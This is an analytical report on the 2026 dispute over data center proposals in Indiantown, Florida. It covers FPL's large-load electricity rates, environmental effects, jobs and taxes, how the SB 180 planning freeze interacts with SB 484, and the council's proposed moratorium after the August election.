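The cost to other customers depends on who pays for the power plants and lines a data center needs. FPL has a special rate for *large-load customers*. In a July presentation, FPL (2026) set the threshold for that rate at 50 megawatts of new demand with a *load factor* (average demand divided by peak demand) of at least 85 percent. A customer with a peak demand of 50 megawatts would therefore have to average at least 42.5 megawatts.

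FPL offers two versions. LLCS-1 covers up to 3 gigawatts of new demand, equivalent to about 2.2 million homes, near FPL's 500-kilovolt transmission lines. LLCS-2 covers qualifying customers everywhere else. Both require a commitment of at least 20 years.

FPL (2026) limits LLCS-1 to three zones: Sunbreak in St. Lucie County, Sugar in Palm Beach County and Tesoro in Martin County. The Tesoro zone shares its name with the land that Indiantown annexed. FPL's tariff has included a large-load service agreement since January 1, 2026, three weeks before the annexation. If the zones date from then, FPL had identified the area as suitable for data centers before the council first voted on the land.

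The most important charge, which pays for new generation, is $11.67 a month per kilowatt under LLCS-1. A 50-megawatt customer would pay $583,500 a month, or about $7 million a year and $140 million over 20 years. At full demand, it would also pay $730,500 a month for its share of the existing system, at $14.61 per kilowatt. These figures exclude energy and fuel charges.

FPL also protects itself against a data center that uses less power than planned or closes early. The customer must pay the whole generation charge and at least 70 percent of the demand charge even if its servers sit idle. For a 50-megawatt data center, that minimum is about $1.09 million a month. A customer that leaves early owes the remaining generation charges at once, discounted to their present value. If the same data center left after five years, those charges would total $105 million before discounting. FPL also requires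 security worth five years of generation charges, or $35 million for this data center, and ten years' worth if the customer's credit rating is below BBB, the lowest investment grade.

What a large customer would pay for power lines is less settled. FPL told North Port's commissioners that it may require such a customer to contribute toward transmission, distribution and other equipment. The amount depends on a system study that the customer pays for.

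These strict terms support FPL's claim that a data center would pay for new generation, but they don't guarantee that it would pay enough. LLCS-1 has a fixed generation charge, while FPL calculates the LLCS-2 charge for each location. If new power plants cost more than FPL assumed for the three zones, other customers could have to cover the difference unless regulators raised the charge.

The threshold would also exclude a 49-megawatt data center under both versions, even though such a facility would use as much power as nearly 36,000 homes.

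### The fight over the 2025 settlement

The large-load rate came out of a wider case about FPL's prices. In November 2025, the Florida Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, unanimously approved a settlement that lets FPL collect another $6.9 billion over four years (Ritchie, 2025, *PSC unanimously approves Florida Power & Light rate hike settlement*). The standard household bill was to rise by $2.50 a month in 2026 in most of FPL's territory.

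Companies that wanted to build data centers had complained about FPL's first proposal. The Florida Energy for Innovation Association (2025) told the commission that the large-load rate was excessive and its terms too burdensome, and that it would drive investment out of Florida. Consumer advocates criticized the settlement, which FPL had negotiated with Walmart, Wawa and other large customers. The Office of Public Counsel, which represents utility customers for the state, calculated that the settlement gave industrial customers nearly $1 billion in subsidies. The Energy and Policy Institute, a utility watchdog, argued in a newsletter that small businesses would also bear costs created by data centers.

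Christina Reichert of Earthjustice told Inside Climate News that FPL was offering developers a "sweetheart deal" in the LLCS-1 zones to build near its existing lines, and that one data center would then attract others. FPL argues that large customers could lower everyone's rates because they help pay for plants and wires that the utility has to maintain anyway.

FPL's argument about lower rates works if a data center pays more than it costs to serve. If serving a data center costs FPL an extra $1.3 million a month and the data center pays $1.5 million, the remaining $200,000 can go toward the existing grid, which benefits other customers. If the extra cost is $1.7 million, other customers lose. The published charges show only what the data center would pay. Reichert's point about clustering could be right in either case, because a discount near existing lines is meant to influence where companies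 build.

The Florida Office of Public Counsel appealed the commission's January 22, 2026, order to the Florida Supreme Court (*Notice of Administrative Appeal*). In November the office argued that business interests had made a lucrative deal for themselves while raising bills for households and small businesses (Meszaros, 2026, *Florida consumer advocate challenges FPL's historic $7 billion rate hike*). The appeal concerns the whole settlement, so the court could rule for either side without deciding whether data centers pay their full costs.

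### Noise and backup generators

Cooling fans run day and night, and operators regularly test their backup generators. The Alliance cited reports of headaches, stress and lost sleep among people living near data centers. It also cited a 2020 review of research on low-frequency noise, with percentages such as 11.7 percent for sleep disorders and 13.3 percent for annoyance. These percentages appear to show how often each effect came up in the research, rather than the share of exposed people who suffered it. The review covered low-frequency noise in general, so it can't show how loud a data center in Indiantown would be.

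If the Alliance's inventory is right, Florida doesn't yet have a hyperscale data center where noise could be measured. The noise reaching neighbors would depend heavily on distance and layout. Sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, provided nothing reflects or blocks it. Project Tango's site is about 1,250 feet from an elementary school. Tesoro Groves covers nearly nine square miles, so FPL could put a data center close to Booker Park or much more than 1,250 feet away. Dry cooling usually needs more fans than evaporative cooling, so a design that saves water can make more noise.

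The 2026 air pollution estimates come from models of particular projects. One study put the health costs of a Vantage data center in Virginia at $53 million to $99 million a year, with 3.4 to 6.5 additional premature deaths. Another estimated health costs of $30 million to $44 million a year for 41 gas turbines that the AI company xAI wanted to operate in Mississippi. Environmental groups publicized both studies, and the Alliance cited them against Project Tango.

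Those figures probably overstate the local effect of a data center that got its power from FPL. The Vantage project would have eight gas turbines and 51 diesel generators on site, and xAI's turbines would also supply power regularly. Backup generators run mainly during tests and outages, but they can still pollute the air nearby. A 50-megawatt center would need 20 generators of 2.5 megawatts each, plus spares. LM Engineering Inspections and Consulting's preliminary worst-case analysis found that fine particles close to such generators could exceed federal health standards when the air is still. The firm cautioned that its paper was not a formal study.

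PBA Holdings says Project Tango probably won't need on-site generators and would use batteries or natural gas if it did. The project's opponents doubt this. A village could settle the question by using the permit to limit the number of generators, their fuel and their testing hours.

### Heat and wildlife

A 50-megawatt data center releases about 50 megawatts of heat. Spread over the 296 acres that Silver Fox first planned to develop, that is about 42 watts per square meter, or a fifth of the sunlight that Florida receives on average over day and night. A 500-megawatt data center on the same land would release about twice the average sunlight. Wind carries much of the heat away, so these figures alone can't show how much temperatures would rise for the neighbors. The effect also depends on the cooling method, because evaporative towers release much of the heat in water vapor, while dry coolers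 blow out hot air.

Hot wastewater could be a bigger problem for wildlife. The Alliance warned that discharges from Project Tango might warm a nearby canal and encourage algal blooms. Dry cooling would largely avoid that risk.

Habitat loss depends on where the buildings go, so people can judge it before they know the load. At Deep Park, the applicant's consultant identified 4.34 acres of wetlands and expected the project to destroy 4.14 of them. The applicant proposed to offset the loss by buying credits from a wetland restoration site elsewhere. The Silver Fox property has about 230 acres of wetlands, more than 50 times as many. The Deep Park consultant also found possible gopher tortoise burrows and recommended a survey within 90 days before construction. The developer could then move any tortoises under a state permit, which is easier than replacing a large wetland.

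Paul Owens of the conservation group 1000 Friends of Florida told Inside Climate News that more than three-quarters of the unprotected land in the Florida Wildlife Corridor, a statewide network of habitats, is agricultural. Building on that farmland could cut routes that animals use, even if each site contained little habitat.

### Jobs

The first Silver Fox plan promised about 400 construction jobs and 300 permanent ones. In a village of 6,800, 300 jobs would matter, especially if residents got a good share of them. But developers' job forecasts deserve some suspicion. Ernie Cox, Project Tango's developer, publicly predicted 500 to 600 permanent jobs. But when PBA Holdings asked in its zoning application to build fewer parking spaces, it argued that it would have "a much lower employee count."

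Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group critical of data centers, calculated that those built in Virginia since 2020 had created about one permanent job for every $54 million invested. At that rate, a $1 billion data center would employ about 19 people, and creating 300 jobs would take about $16 billion. The ratio makes data centers look especially poor at creating jobs because servers are so expensive, but it is still a useful check on a promise of hundreds of jobs.

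Building a data center employs more people than running one, but only for a short time. Workers with the necessary electrical and mechanical skills may come from elsewhere in South Florida and leave when the building is finished. The number of permanent jobs matters more to residents who hope for enough steady customers to support a supermarket.

### Taxes

Taxes are the stronger economic argument. Loudoun County, Virginia, collects more than $1.2 billion a year in local taxes from data centers, according to Florida Politics' *As state lawmakers look to court data centers*. But the county has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, so its revenue is a poor guide to what one project would bring in.

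Developers proposed a billion-dollar data center in St. Lucie County, just north of Martin, but later withdrew it. Florida governments set property tax rates in mills, each equal to $1 per $1,000 of taxable value. If the project's taxable value had been the full $1 billion, each mill would have raised $1 million a year. At an assumed combined rate of 20 mills, the county, schools and other local bodies would together have collected about $20 million a year.

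Indiantown would receive only the tax revenue from its own rate. For a similar project inside the village, each mill would raise $1 million a year, or about $147 per resident. That could make a real difference to a small government that depends on state grants, but revenue from one mill would take more than 30 years to cover the $33.4 million cost of the new water plant.

Cox has promised hundreds of millions of dollars a year from Project Tango. At a tax rate of 20 mills, even $200 million would require $10 billion in taxable property. A very large AI data center might reach that, because Florida taxes business equipment as well as buildings. But servers lose value within a few years, so the revenue would fall unless the operator kept replacing them.

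The state also offers data centers a sales tax exemption. The minimum computing load to qualify rose from 15 to 100 megawatts, according to the Compute Law Blog, so only the largest projects can get it. The exemption would not reduce the property tax that a village collects.

### What a plan has to specify

Nobody can estimate the water or power use of a data center at Tesoro Groves yet, because FPL has not proposed a building there. Even a more detailed plan can still lack the information needed for an estimate. Deep Park's application described seven buildings, 22.5 acres of stormwater ponds and the daily demand for drinking water, but gave no definite electrical load or cooling method. The water management district had received no water permit application for Project Tango as of July 10, five days before Palm Beach County's commissioners were due to vote on the project.

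A village could refuse to schedule a final vote until the developer supplied the maximum load in megawatts, the cooling design and its water use on the hottest day, and the number of generators. FPL usually takes six to nine months to study a large new customer, and a developer whose study is complete should already know the load.

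## The July 2026 proposal for a 90-day pause and the dispute over state law

By July 2026, Silver Fox 606 had withdrawn its first plan, and FPL had not asked to build anything specific at Tesoro Groves. Indiantown council member Karen Onsager used this time between proposals to ask the council to stop taking data center applications for 90 days and to renew her request for a public workshop with outside experts, WQCS reported.

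Onsager had voted for the Tesoro Groves zoning in April. In July, she was mainly concerned that the new council would start after the August election with a decision on a data center "without any information." A 90-day pause beginning in July would have lasted into October.

She told the council, "I am simply requesting sufficient time for the council to conduct due diligence," and said she was not proposing to amend the village's land development regulations or add requirements for applicants. Her wording followed the language of SB 180, the 2025 state law on local planning after hurricanes, probably because she was trying to avoid violating it. But village attorney Wade Vose advised that an "administrative pause" would violate SB 180 whether it lasted 90 days or 12 months.

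Mayor Carmine Dipaolo and village manager Taryn Kryzda worried about state funding. Dipaolo argued that if residents had needed to raise the $120 million in state grants themselves, "it'd be 100 years before they have clean water." Kryzda said that in her experience, when a local government challenges the state or federal government, "the first thing they look to do is withhold funding." The village still wanted the legislature to pay about two-thirds of the cost of its new water plant.

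The proposal went no further. Council members instead discussed holding an information meeting with speakers from the water management district, utilities and the data center field, and tentatively chose August 8. The meeting probably never took place. The village had not yet put it on the official calendar when WQCS reported the date, and no news outlet appears to have covered it. In late August, council member Janet Hernandez again asked for a workshop on large developments.

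### What SB 180 forbids

Governor Ron DeSantis signed SB 180 on June 26, 2025. Most of the law concerns hurricane recovery, but its text, the Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2025-190* (2025), also restricts local planning in two separate places that are easy to confuse.

| | Freeze after the 2024 hurricanes | Limits for a year after a hurricane |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Counties in the federal disaster declarations for Debby, Helene or Milton, and their municipalities | Counties in a disaster declaration within 100 miles of the hurricane's track, and their municipalities |
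| Period | August 1, 2024, to October 1, 2027 | One year from landfall |
| Moratoriums it forbids | On property that those hurricanes damaged | On any property |
| Stricter plans, rules and review procedures | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Who may sue | Residents and business owners | Anyone |

Milton, the last of the three storms, made landfall in October 2024, so the one-year period after its landfall had ended well before Onsager made her proposal. The argument in Indiantown was about the longer freeze. The *SB 180 Complaint For Declaratory Relief* (2025), filed by the local governments that sued over that freeze, says it covers the whole state, including all 67 counties and 411 municipalities.

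During the freeze, a local government may not even propose a "more restrictive or burdensome" amendment to its comprehensive plan, land development regulations, or procedures for reviewing site plans and permits. Any such measure is void from the start. The law exempts changes that a private owner requests for its own property, so a village can still obtain stricter conditions in a negotiated zoning agreement like the one for Tesoro Groves.

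SB 180 does not define "more restrictive or burdensome," but a new rule has to be compared with the existing ones. This is why the dispute over Indiantown's heavy industrial district matters. If Silver Fox's lawyer is right that the district already allows data centers, a moratorium would take away a use the owner already had. A moratorium would take away much less in Alachua County, where officials have told residents that the existing plan and code allow no large data center.

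The freeze's clause on moratoriums covers only "any property damaged by such hurricanes," so it would not stop a data center pause on land the storms did not damage. Lawmakers wrote the one-year limit to cover moratoriums on any property, so they evidently knew how to impose a wider ban. A lawyer defending the village could argue that they chose not to impose one in the freeze.

Vose could rely on the other prohibitions. He considered a moratorium ordinance a land development regulation, and one that stops applications is stricter than one that allows them. Onsager's version involved no ordinance, but if the council told staff to stop accepting applications, the village would be changing its review procedure and making it more burdensome for applicants. Vose probably had this argument in mind in July.

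If every moratorium already counts as a stricter rule or procedure, as his reading implies, the clause on storm-damaged property is redundant, and courts try to avoid interpretations with that result. His reading could still be correct, because legislators often repeat themselves to be safe and nothing in SB 180 expressly permits moratoriums on undamaged land.

### Lawsuits and legal fees

A resident or business owner can sue to enforce the freeze. Normally, someone who asks a court to suspend an ordinance before trial must show, among other things, that waiting would cause irreparable harm. Under SB 180, a plaintiff is entitled to a preliminary injunction if the complaint shows a violation. A plaintiff who wins also recovers reasonable attorney fees, but the freeze provision doesn't give a local government the same right if it wins.

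The village could avoid owing fees or damages by withdrawing a proposed moratorium within 14 days of receiving written notice that it violated the freeze. If the moratorium were already in force, the council would have 14 days to announce a repeal and another 14 to complete it. Four weeks is tight for a village that needs a planning board hearing and two council votes to change its development rules.

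None of these penalties involves state grants. Dipaolo and Kryzda described a political danger, since legislators could turn down the village's next request regardless of who had the better legal argument. Reports of the July meeting don't mention anyone citing a Florida town that had lost money over a moratorium. Still, with so many grants at stake, the village had reason to be more cautious than a large county.

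### How the state and the courts have applied the freeze

State officials have read SB 180 broadly. 1000 Friends of Florida's *Local Impacts of SB 180* lists a local policy that applied only to new development, not to hurricane rebuilding. The Florida Department of Commerce, which reviews changes to comprehensive plans, still found that the policy violated the law. A data center in Indiantown would also be new development, so the village could not rely on the argument that SB 180 is only about rebuilding.

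Brevard County, on the Atlantic coast, had an even stronger case for an exception, because the legislature had required it to amend its plan to protect a stretch of barrier island and the Indian River Lagoon. SB 180 voided those amendments too.

The department voided plan changes in Ocoee, a city near Orlando. The city challenged the decision, but an administrative law judge rejected the challenge in late 2025, FlaglerLive reported.

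Palm Coast, a city north of Daytona Beach, lost in court over a different kind of measure. In 2025 it raised three *impact fees*, which builders pay toward the public facilities that new development needs, adding $5,881 to the cost of a single-family home. Circuit Judge Sandra Upchurch ruled that the higher fees were a more burdensome land development regulation, according to the Palm Coast Observer's *Judge rules Palm Coast impact fee increases violate state law* (2026). The city disagreed and was considering an appeal in August. Other claims in the case were still undecided.

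The ruling helps Silver Fox's lawyers. Builders can still build after paying a higher fee, while a moratorium stops them, so a judge who applies SB 180 to the fee could easily apply it to a moratorium. But a trial judge's ruling does not bind judges elsewhere, and the case did not involve data centers or SB 484.

The situation in Deltona, between Orlando and Daytona Beach, was closer to Indiantown's. On June 30, 2025, four days after SB 180 became law, the city approved a nine-month moratorium on residential development so it could study flooding and infrastructure. Developers responded with a formal pre-suit notice, according to 1000 Friends of Florida.

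Twenty-five other cities and counties sued in Leon County to overturn the freeze itself. They argued that legislators had added sweeping planning restrictions to an emergency bill at the last minute, violating the state constitution's single-subject rule for laws, and called the restrictions an unfunded mandate. In December 2025 a judge refused to block the law but let the case continue, according to WUSF's *Judge refuses to halt growth law* (2025).

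Judge Angela Dempsey then dismissed most of the main complaint on March 31, 2026, according to Hoodline's *Tallahassee Judge Guts Challenge to Florida Growth Law, but Fight Rages On* (2026), which the outlet labels as AI-assisted. The order left the freeze in place, but claims that the law is vague and arbitrary and that it imposes an unfunded mandate survived. The vagueness claim has some force because so much depends on an undefined phrase.

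SB 840, a bill by Senator Nick DiCeglie, would have ended the freeze early, on June 30, 2026, according to Central Florida Public Media's *DiCeglie's bill to fix controversial SB 180 moves forward* (2026). It would also have reduced the area covered by the one-year limits from within 100 miles of a hurricane's track to within 50. The Senate passed the bill 38-0, as FlaglerLive's *Florida Senate Approves Fix for SB 180's Unintended Consequences on Land-Use Law* (2026) reported, but it died in a House subcommittee on March 13, according to FastDemocracy's *Land Use Regulations for Local Governments Affected by Natural Disasters*.

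The House did not agree, so the freeze stayed in force instead of ending just before Onsager proposed her pause. *How Florida's 2025 Emergencies Law Sped Up Hotel Approval on Miami Beach* (Madrid, Sellers and colleagues, 2026), a July 29 alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, still described the freeze as statewide and running to October 2027.

### What SB 484 requires of large data centers

DeSantis signed SB 484 on May 7, 2026. The Senate had passed it 31-6 and the House 92-16, according to The Capitolist's *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users* (2026). The law's clause on local planning took effect immediately, a week after Indiantown's council approved the Tesoro Groves zoning. Most of the other provisions took effect on July 1.

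The Florida Legislature's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026) applies to an electricity customer that expects a monthly peak load of at least 50 megawatts at one location, measured as the highest 15-minute average. The law combines the loads of companies that share a site and bars a customer from dividing its load among several connections to stay below the threshold.

Unlike FPL's large-load rate, SB 484's definition sets no minimum load factor. It would therefore cover a data center that peaked at 50 megawatts and averaged 30, which the rate FPL described in July would not. The law gave every investor-owned electric utility until October 1, 2026, to file a compliant tariff.

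Those tariffs must "reasonably ensure" that each large customer pays the full cost of serving it, including new connections, transmission and power plants. They may not shift the risk of nonpayment to other customers. The Public Service Commission can approve tools that FPL already uses, such as minimum demand charges, financial guarantees and fees for leaving early. How strict the law is will depend mostly on what the commission accepts as reasonable. In August, one of the country's largest energy holding companies was already probing that question, according to *New state law to protect consumers from data center costs* (Payne, 2026).

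Utilities must also keep the right to cut a large customer's power when the grid is unstable or public safety requires it. They may not knowingly serve a large customer that is based in a "foreign country of concern" or controlled by the government of one. To comply, FPL would need to know who was behind a data center. The public never learned who was behind the first Silver Fox plan.

The water rules apply to data centers with the same 50-megawatt peak. A water management district must hold a hearing before it approves a permit for one. The district must deny the permit if the proposed use would harm the area's water resources or if local zoning and planning rules prohibit it. It must grant the permit if the applicant shows that the use is reasonable and beneficial, doesn't interfere with existing legal users and is consistent with the public interest.

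An applicant that wants at least 100,000 gallons a day must list every source and loss of water and submit a conservation plan. A 50-megawatt data center that relied entirely on evaporative cooling would use almost five times that amount, while a truly "waterless" one should stay well below it. The district must also require treated wastewater instead of fresh water if a suitable supply reaches the property and using it is feasible.

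These rules may leave a gap in Indiantown because they govern permits that a data center seeks for itself. A data center that bought all its water from the village utility might not need its own permit, and the village would then have to ask the same questions.

SB 484 slightly limited secrecy around data centers. Economic development agencies could already keep a company's plans confidential for 12 months at the company's written request, then extend that period by up to another 12. The law removes the extension for data centers. The initial 12-month exemption predates SB 484, although Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto approves data center moratorium, but controversial project can advance* (2026) described it as something the new law allows. WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026) noted that local officials can still sign nondisclosure agreements.

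The law also requires an independent study of large data centers, with recommendations on where to put them and how to reduce their effects. The study is due on July 1, 2027, three months before the SB 180 freeze ends. A village that wanted to base its rules on the study would have to wait about a year.

### Whether SB 484 makes room for a moratorium

In the planning clause, the legislature finds that large electricity users may raise unusual planning problems and states its intent that local plans and land development regulations "shall" address them. The clause also provides that local governments "shall maintain the authority" to exercise the planning powers "granted by law" over these users. SB 484 does not mention moratoriums or SB 180.

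Martin County's attorney, Elysse Elder, thought this was enough to make a moratorium possible, though she called the question a gray area when the county commission discussed it on August 25. She told the commissioners that SB 180 restricts counties, but that SB 484 came later and calls for local rules on data centers. When the two laws are read together, she said, the newer one "usually would kind of provide an avenue" for a moratorium, according to WQCS's *Martin County moves forward with data center moratorium*.

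James Fishback, a former candidate for governor, made the argument more strongly in Indiantown on September 1, when he told the council that "SB 464" directly overrode parts of SB 180 and gave the power to the council, WQCS reported. He almost certainly meant SB 484, because he described a law that DeSantis had signed and that gave local governments authority over data centers.

Silver Fox's lawyers disagreed. Bob Raynes told the council in late August that SB 180 would prohibit both a moratorium and a declaration of zoning in progress, WQCS reported. He added that his client had property rights and had formed expectations when it acquired the land. Other development lawyers had read SB 180 similarly before SB 484 existed. *Florida Senate Bill 180 (2025) Prohibits Moratoriums, More Restrictive Land Development Regulations* (De Yurre, 2025) is one example.

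A Florida court would first try to give effect to both statutes. It would find that the newer one implicitly repealed the older only if the two could not both be applied. If they conflict, a specific law usually prevails over a general one, and a later law over an earlier one.

Elder's reading is stronger on timing and probably on specificity. SB 180 covers every kind of development, while SB 484's clause covers only large electricity users. If local governments can't adopt stricter rules for data centers until October 2027, it's hard to see how they could use new regulations to address the problems the legislature identified. Lawmakers also made the clause effective immediately, which would be odd if it changed nothing for almost 17 months.

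But the wording supports Vose and Raynes. To "maintain" authority means to keep existing authority, and in May 2026 the powers "granted by law" were already subject to SB 180. On this reading the clause still has a purpose, because it stops a developer from arguing that the new state rules on electricity and water displace local zoning. Local governments could keep applying their existing rules to data centers and could write stricter ones when the freeze ends. The two laws would not conflict, so a court would not need to prefer the later or more specific one.

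Lawmakers could also have written an explicit exception. In the water section of the same law, they used the word "notwithstanding" to override an existing rule on permit hearings, but they put nothing similar in the planning clause. The Florida Senate's summary describes the clause as maintaining local authority and does not mention an exemption from SB 180.

The failure of SB 840 weakly supports the same conclusion. The legislature considered ending the freeze in the same session it passed SB 484, but the House let the proposal die. Still, a representative could oppose lifting the freeze for all development and favor an exception for data centers. An earlier version of SB 484, the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 484* (2026), already contained the planning language, and its drafters may have expected SB 840 to remove the freeze separately.

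1000 Friends of Florida, which supports local control, doubted that SB 484 would solve the problem. In an opinion piece published by The Invading Sea (2026) shortly before DeSantis signed the bill, the group warned that Florida would have laws saying "two opposite things about local comprehensive planning" and called for fixing SB 180.

On the text alone, Vose has the somewhat better argument, but a judge could reasonably accept Elder's. The Brevard County case shows that SB 180 can still restrict a county when the legislature has required local planning. It doesn't settle this dispute, though, because that requirement predated SB 180, while SB 484 came later.

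Elder's argument would have done little for the pause Onsager proposed in July. To avoid conflict with SB 180, Onsager had expressly avoided proposing a regulation. But SB 484, the newer law and the one most likely to help her, refers to comprehensive planning and land development regulations. An ordinance would have a better chance because it at least uses the kind of power SB 484 mentions.

SB 484 preserves planning authority over large customers, those drawing 50 megawatts or more, so it does not support a moratorium that also covers a 20-megawatt data center. An ordinance with the same threshold would be easier to defend, but a developer could avoid it by designing a data center to draw 49 megawatts.

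### What a defensible moratorium would need

Before SB 180, Florida courts were fairly willing to allow temporary moratoriums. Draft findings for a data center moratorium in Madison County, in the *Regular Meeting Jul 08 2026 Agenda* (2026), cite a 2004 decision, *WCI Communities v. City of Coral Springs*, which allows a moratorium that preserves the status quo and is rationally connected to an effort to change development rules. The Fourth District Court of Appeal, which decided the case, also covers Martin County, so trial judges there have to follow the decision.

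But the decision came 21 years before SB 180, and a city cannot use its ordinary power to adopt a moratorium if state law forbids one. The test also depends on the government being able to enact the rules it is working on. If SB 180 blocks stricter data center rules until October 2027, a village that paused applications while it wrote them would have trouble justifying the pause, but if SB 484 permits the rules, a short pause to prepare them looks much more reasonable.

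A permanent ban would be harder to defend. Joshua Florence, a candidate for the county commission in Putnam County, south of Jacksonville, supported a moratorium there but argued that SB 484 does not authorize an outright ban. Florence (2026) wrote in *Preparing Putnam County for Large-Scale Data Center Development* that any local rule would still have to be reasonable and survive court review. He proposed a six-month moratorium, renewable once, with a fact-finding committee to report at least 60 days before it ended. His reading of the law is consistent with WUSF's report that SB 484 reinforces local power to refuse data centers, since refusing a project under existing zoning is different from banning data centers everywhere.

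No court appears to have ruled on whether SB 180 prohibits a data center moratorium or whether SB 484 creates an exception. Florida's attorney general does not seem to have issued an opinion on either question. After DeSantis signed SB 484, officials in Pinellas County, on the Gulf coast, were waiting for legal opinions on whether it overrode parts of SB 180, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *DeSantis signs bill regulating costs, water use tied to large-scale data centers*.

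Many local governments went ahead without an answer, including DeSoto and Sarasota counties in July. Their willingness to take the risk isn't evidence that the moratoriums are legal. The Department of Commerce can reject a comprehensive plan amendment during its review, but a moratorium ordinance usually stands until someone sues, so commissioners who face no determined developer may never have to defend theirs. Two lawyers for Silver Fox 606 had already told Indiantown's council that the company would fight.

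Part of the dispute may end before a court rules on it. Martin County's one-year moratorium would last until late October 2027, a few weeks after the freeze ends. From October 1, 2027, the county could adopt stricter data center rules without relying on SB 484, unless a new hurricane triggered SB 180's separate one-year limits.

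## The August election and Indiantown's special meeting of September 1

Weeks after Indiantown's council let Karen Onsager's 90-day pause drop, voters removed her, Mayor Carmine Dipaolo and council member Angelina Perez from office. The new council began considering a longer pause almost immediately and called a special meeting for September 1. That night it put off a decision until it had new legal advice, and it fired the village manager.

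### Three incumbents lose their seats

Indiantown holds nonpartisan elections in even-numbered years, with two council seats on the ballot one time and three the next, according to the Village of Indiantown's *village elections*. Three of the five seats were up on August 18, 2026, so the vote could change the council's majority. WQCS's *Martin County primary results* (2026) gave these results:

| Seat | Winner | Incumbent | Third candidate |
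|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Christa Miley, 39.4% | Carmine Dipaolo, 32.1% | Octavius Thompson, 8.5% |
| 4 | Anthony Dowling, 51.6% | Angelina Perez, 32.1% | Ana Farias, 16.3% |
| 5 | Janet Hernandez, 63.7% | Karen Onsager, 36.3% | None |

The figures for Seat 3 add up to only 80 percent, so at least one is a misprint. If only one is wrong, either Miley received 59.4 percent and beat the mayor by 27.3 points, or Thompson received 28.5 percent and Miley beat the mayor by 7.3 points. Dipaolo's figure can't be the only error, because the missing 20 points would have given him 52.1 percent and he would have won. In Seat 5, a third candidate, Stephen Diego Mateo, had withdrawn, according to the Village of Indiantown's *2026 Candidate Information*.

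The winners had experience in village government. Dowling, an Army veteran, had helped incorporate Indiantown, and he and Hernandez had both served on its first council. Miley, a correctional officer, sat on the planning board and was one of two members who voted against the Tesoro Groves zoning in April.

Data centers were an issue in the campaign, but it is hard to tell how many votes they influenced. Of the three winners, only Dowling listed data centers among the priorities WQCS published. He wanted to push back against them, protect water quality and create jobs. Hernandez listed transparency, infrastructure and smart growth. Miley's list was similar, with public safety instead of transparency. All of these subjects were related to data centers in Indiantown that summer, but a candidate could run on them in any growing town.

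All three incumbents belonged to the council that had unanimously approved Tesoro Groves. Onsager, who had proposed a pause, received 36.3 percent of the vote. Dipaolo, who had argued against one, received 32.1 percent, as did Perez. If voters had been choosing mainly on the question of a pause, the gap between Onsager and Dipaolo should have been much larger, and even the small gap may have come from her facing one challenger instead of two. The similar shares suggest that voters were judging the council as a group. Kimberly Jackson Brown, a resident, said afterward that the council "had lost the trust of the people," according to WPTV's *Indiantown's new interim village manager vows transparency after surprise appointment*.

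Candidates who favored slower growth also won elsewhere in the county that day. Christopher Collins won an open seat on the county commission with 49 percent of the vote, and Sarah Heard, a commissioner for 24 years, kept her seat by 2.6 points. Some of the discontent in Indiantown was probably part of this wider resistance to development, although Heard's narrow win shows its limits.

### Hernandez asks for time

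WQCS reported that Wade Vose, the village attorney for eight years, resigned on election day, August 18. WPTV listed his resignation among the events of the September 1 meeting. Both accounts could be right if he gave notice on August 18 and stayed until September 1, and he did still advise the council between those dates. Neither station reported his reason. The polls were open until 7 p.m., so unless he resigned late that evening, he did not yet know who had won.

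The new council met in late August, the same week that the county commission first discussed a moratorium, on August 25. The most likely date is Thursday, August 27, because the council held several of its other meetings that year on Thursdays.

Hernandez asked Vose to draft a zoning-in-progress measure for hyperscale data centers, which would hold applications while the village worked on new rules. She wanted a workshop on large developments and, according to WQCS, "time to review our water and utility capacities." July's loss of water pressure gave her good reason to worry about capacity.

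She called the measure both an ordinance and a resolution. An ordinance of this kind needs a planning board hearing and two council votes, while a council can normally pass a resolution in one evening. She also said she did not intend to create "unnecessary burdensome regulations." Like Onsager in July, she seemed to be choosing her words with SB 180 in mind.

A resident told the council that the village was already falling behind. On August 24 alone, the resident said, "two different movements took place on data centers" in the village's development process. WQCS did not identify the movements, which could have been new applications, revised drawings, or staff comments on an existing plan.

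One of the two probably involved Silver Fox. WQCS described Silver Fox 606 that week as "one of the applicants" for a data center, and Solache reported that the company took a revised plan to the public in September. The second is much harder to guess. It could have been another Silver Fox document, a step at Tesoro Groves or a plan for different land. The date is also slightly doubtful. The resident placed August 24 in "last week," but if the council met on August 27, August 24 was the Monday of the same week. The village's permit records would settle both questions.

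Vose told Hernandez that a moratorium would have to go through the full procedure for an ordinance, and he offered to have something for the council to review by its next meeting. Some members wondered whether they could tell staff to start at once. Vose suggested a special meeting so that the council could give the instruction formally under an item on a published agenda.

Bob Raynes, representing Silver Fox 606, told the council that the company would oppose either a moratorium or zoning in progress. The council still voted unanimously to meet on September 1. That vote committed members only to a discussion, so it is weak evidence of how many supported a pause.

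### What the council could do on September 1

The council could not have adopted a moratorium ordinance on September 1, because the planning board had not held its hearing. At most, it could have told staff to start drafting one or passed a resolution that put applications on hold in the meantime. WPTV referred to a "proposed resolution," and a resident who opposed it called it a "one year pause."

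A resolution could have stopped applications immediately. Without one, Silver Fox or another developer could file while the village was drafting its ordinance. But the resolution was also open to legal challenge, because it would have stopped applications for four times as long as the pause Vose had advised against in July.

### Silver Fox offers talks or a lawsuit

Ethan Loeb, another lawyer for Silver Fox 606, argued that his client's zoning already allowed a data center. He then told the council members that if they did not vote that night, there could be a "cool down period," with an open house where residents and the company could talk. Otherwise, he said, "there is going to be a lawsuit that is filed."

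Loeb also said that the project's end user was willing to come and provide more information. This was potentially the most useful part of the offer, because the public had never learned who would operate the first Silver Fox data center. It suggested that Silver Fox 606 had a particular company in mind, although Loeb did not name it in the remarks WQCS quoted.

WQCS described his proposal as "a pause on development," but in the remarks it quoted, he offered only a meeting and more information. He didn't say that Silver Fox would hold back its application or how long the cooling-off period would last. Without a promise not to file, only the council would be giving something up. The council could have asked Silver Fox to agree in writing not to file for 90 days, which would have given the village time for studies without testing SB 180.

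The threat was still serious, because SB 180 favors plaintiffs on injunctions and legal fees. Raynes had already told the council that the company would challenge a pause, so members had at least a few days to consider the possibility before Loeb stated it bluntly.

### Residents who wanted a pause

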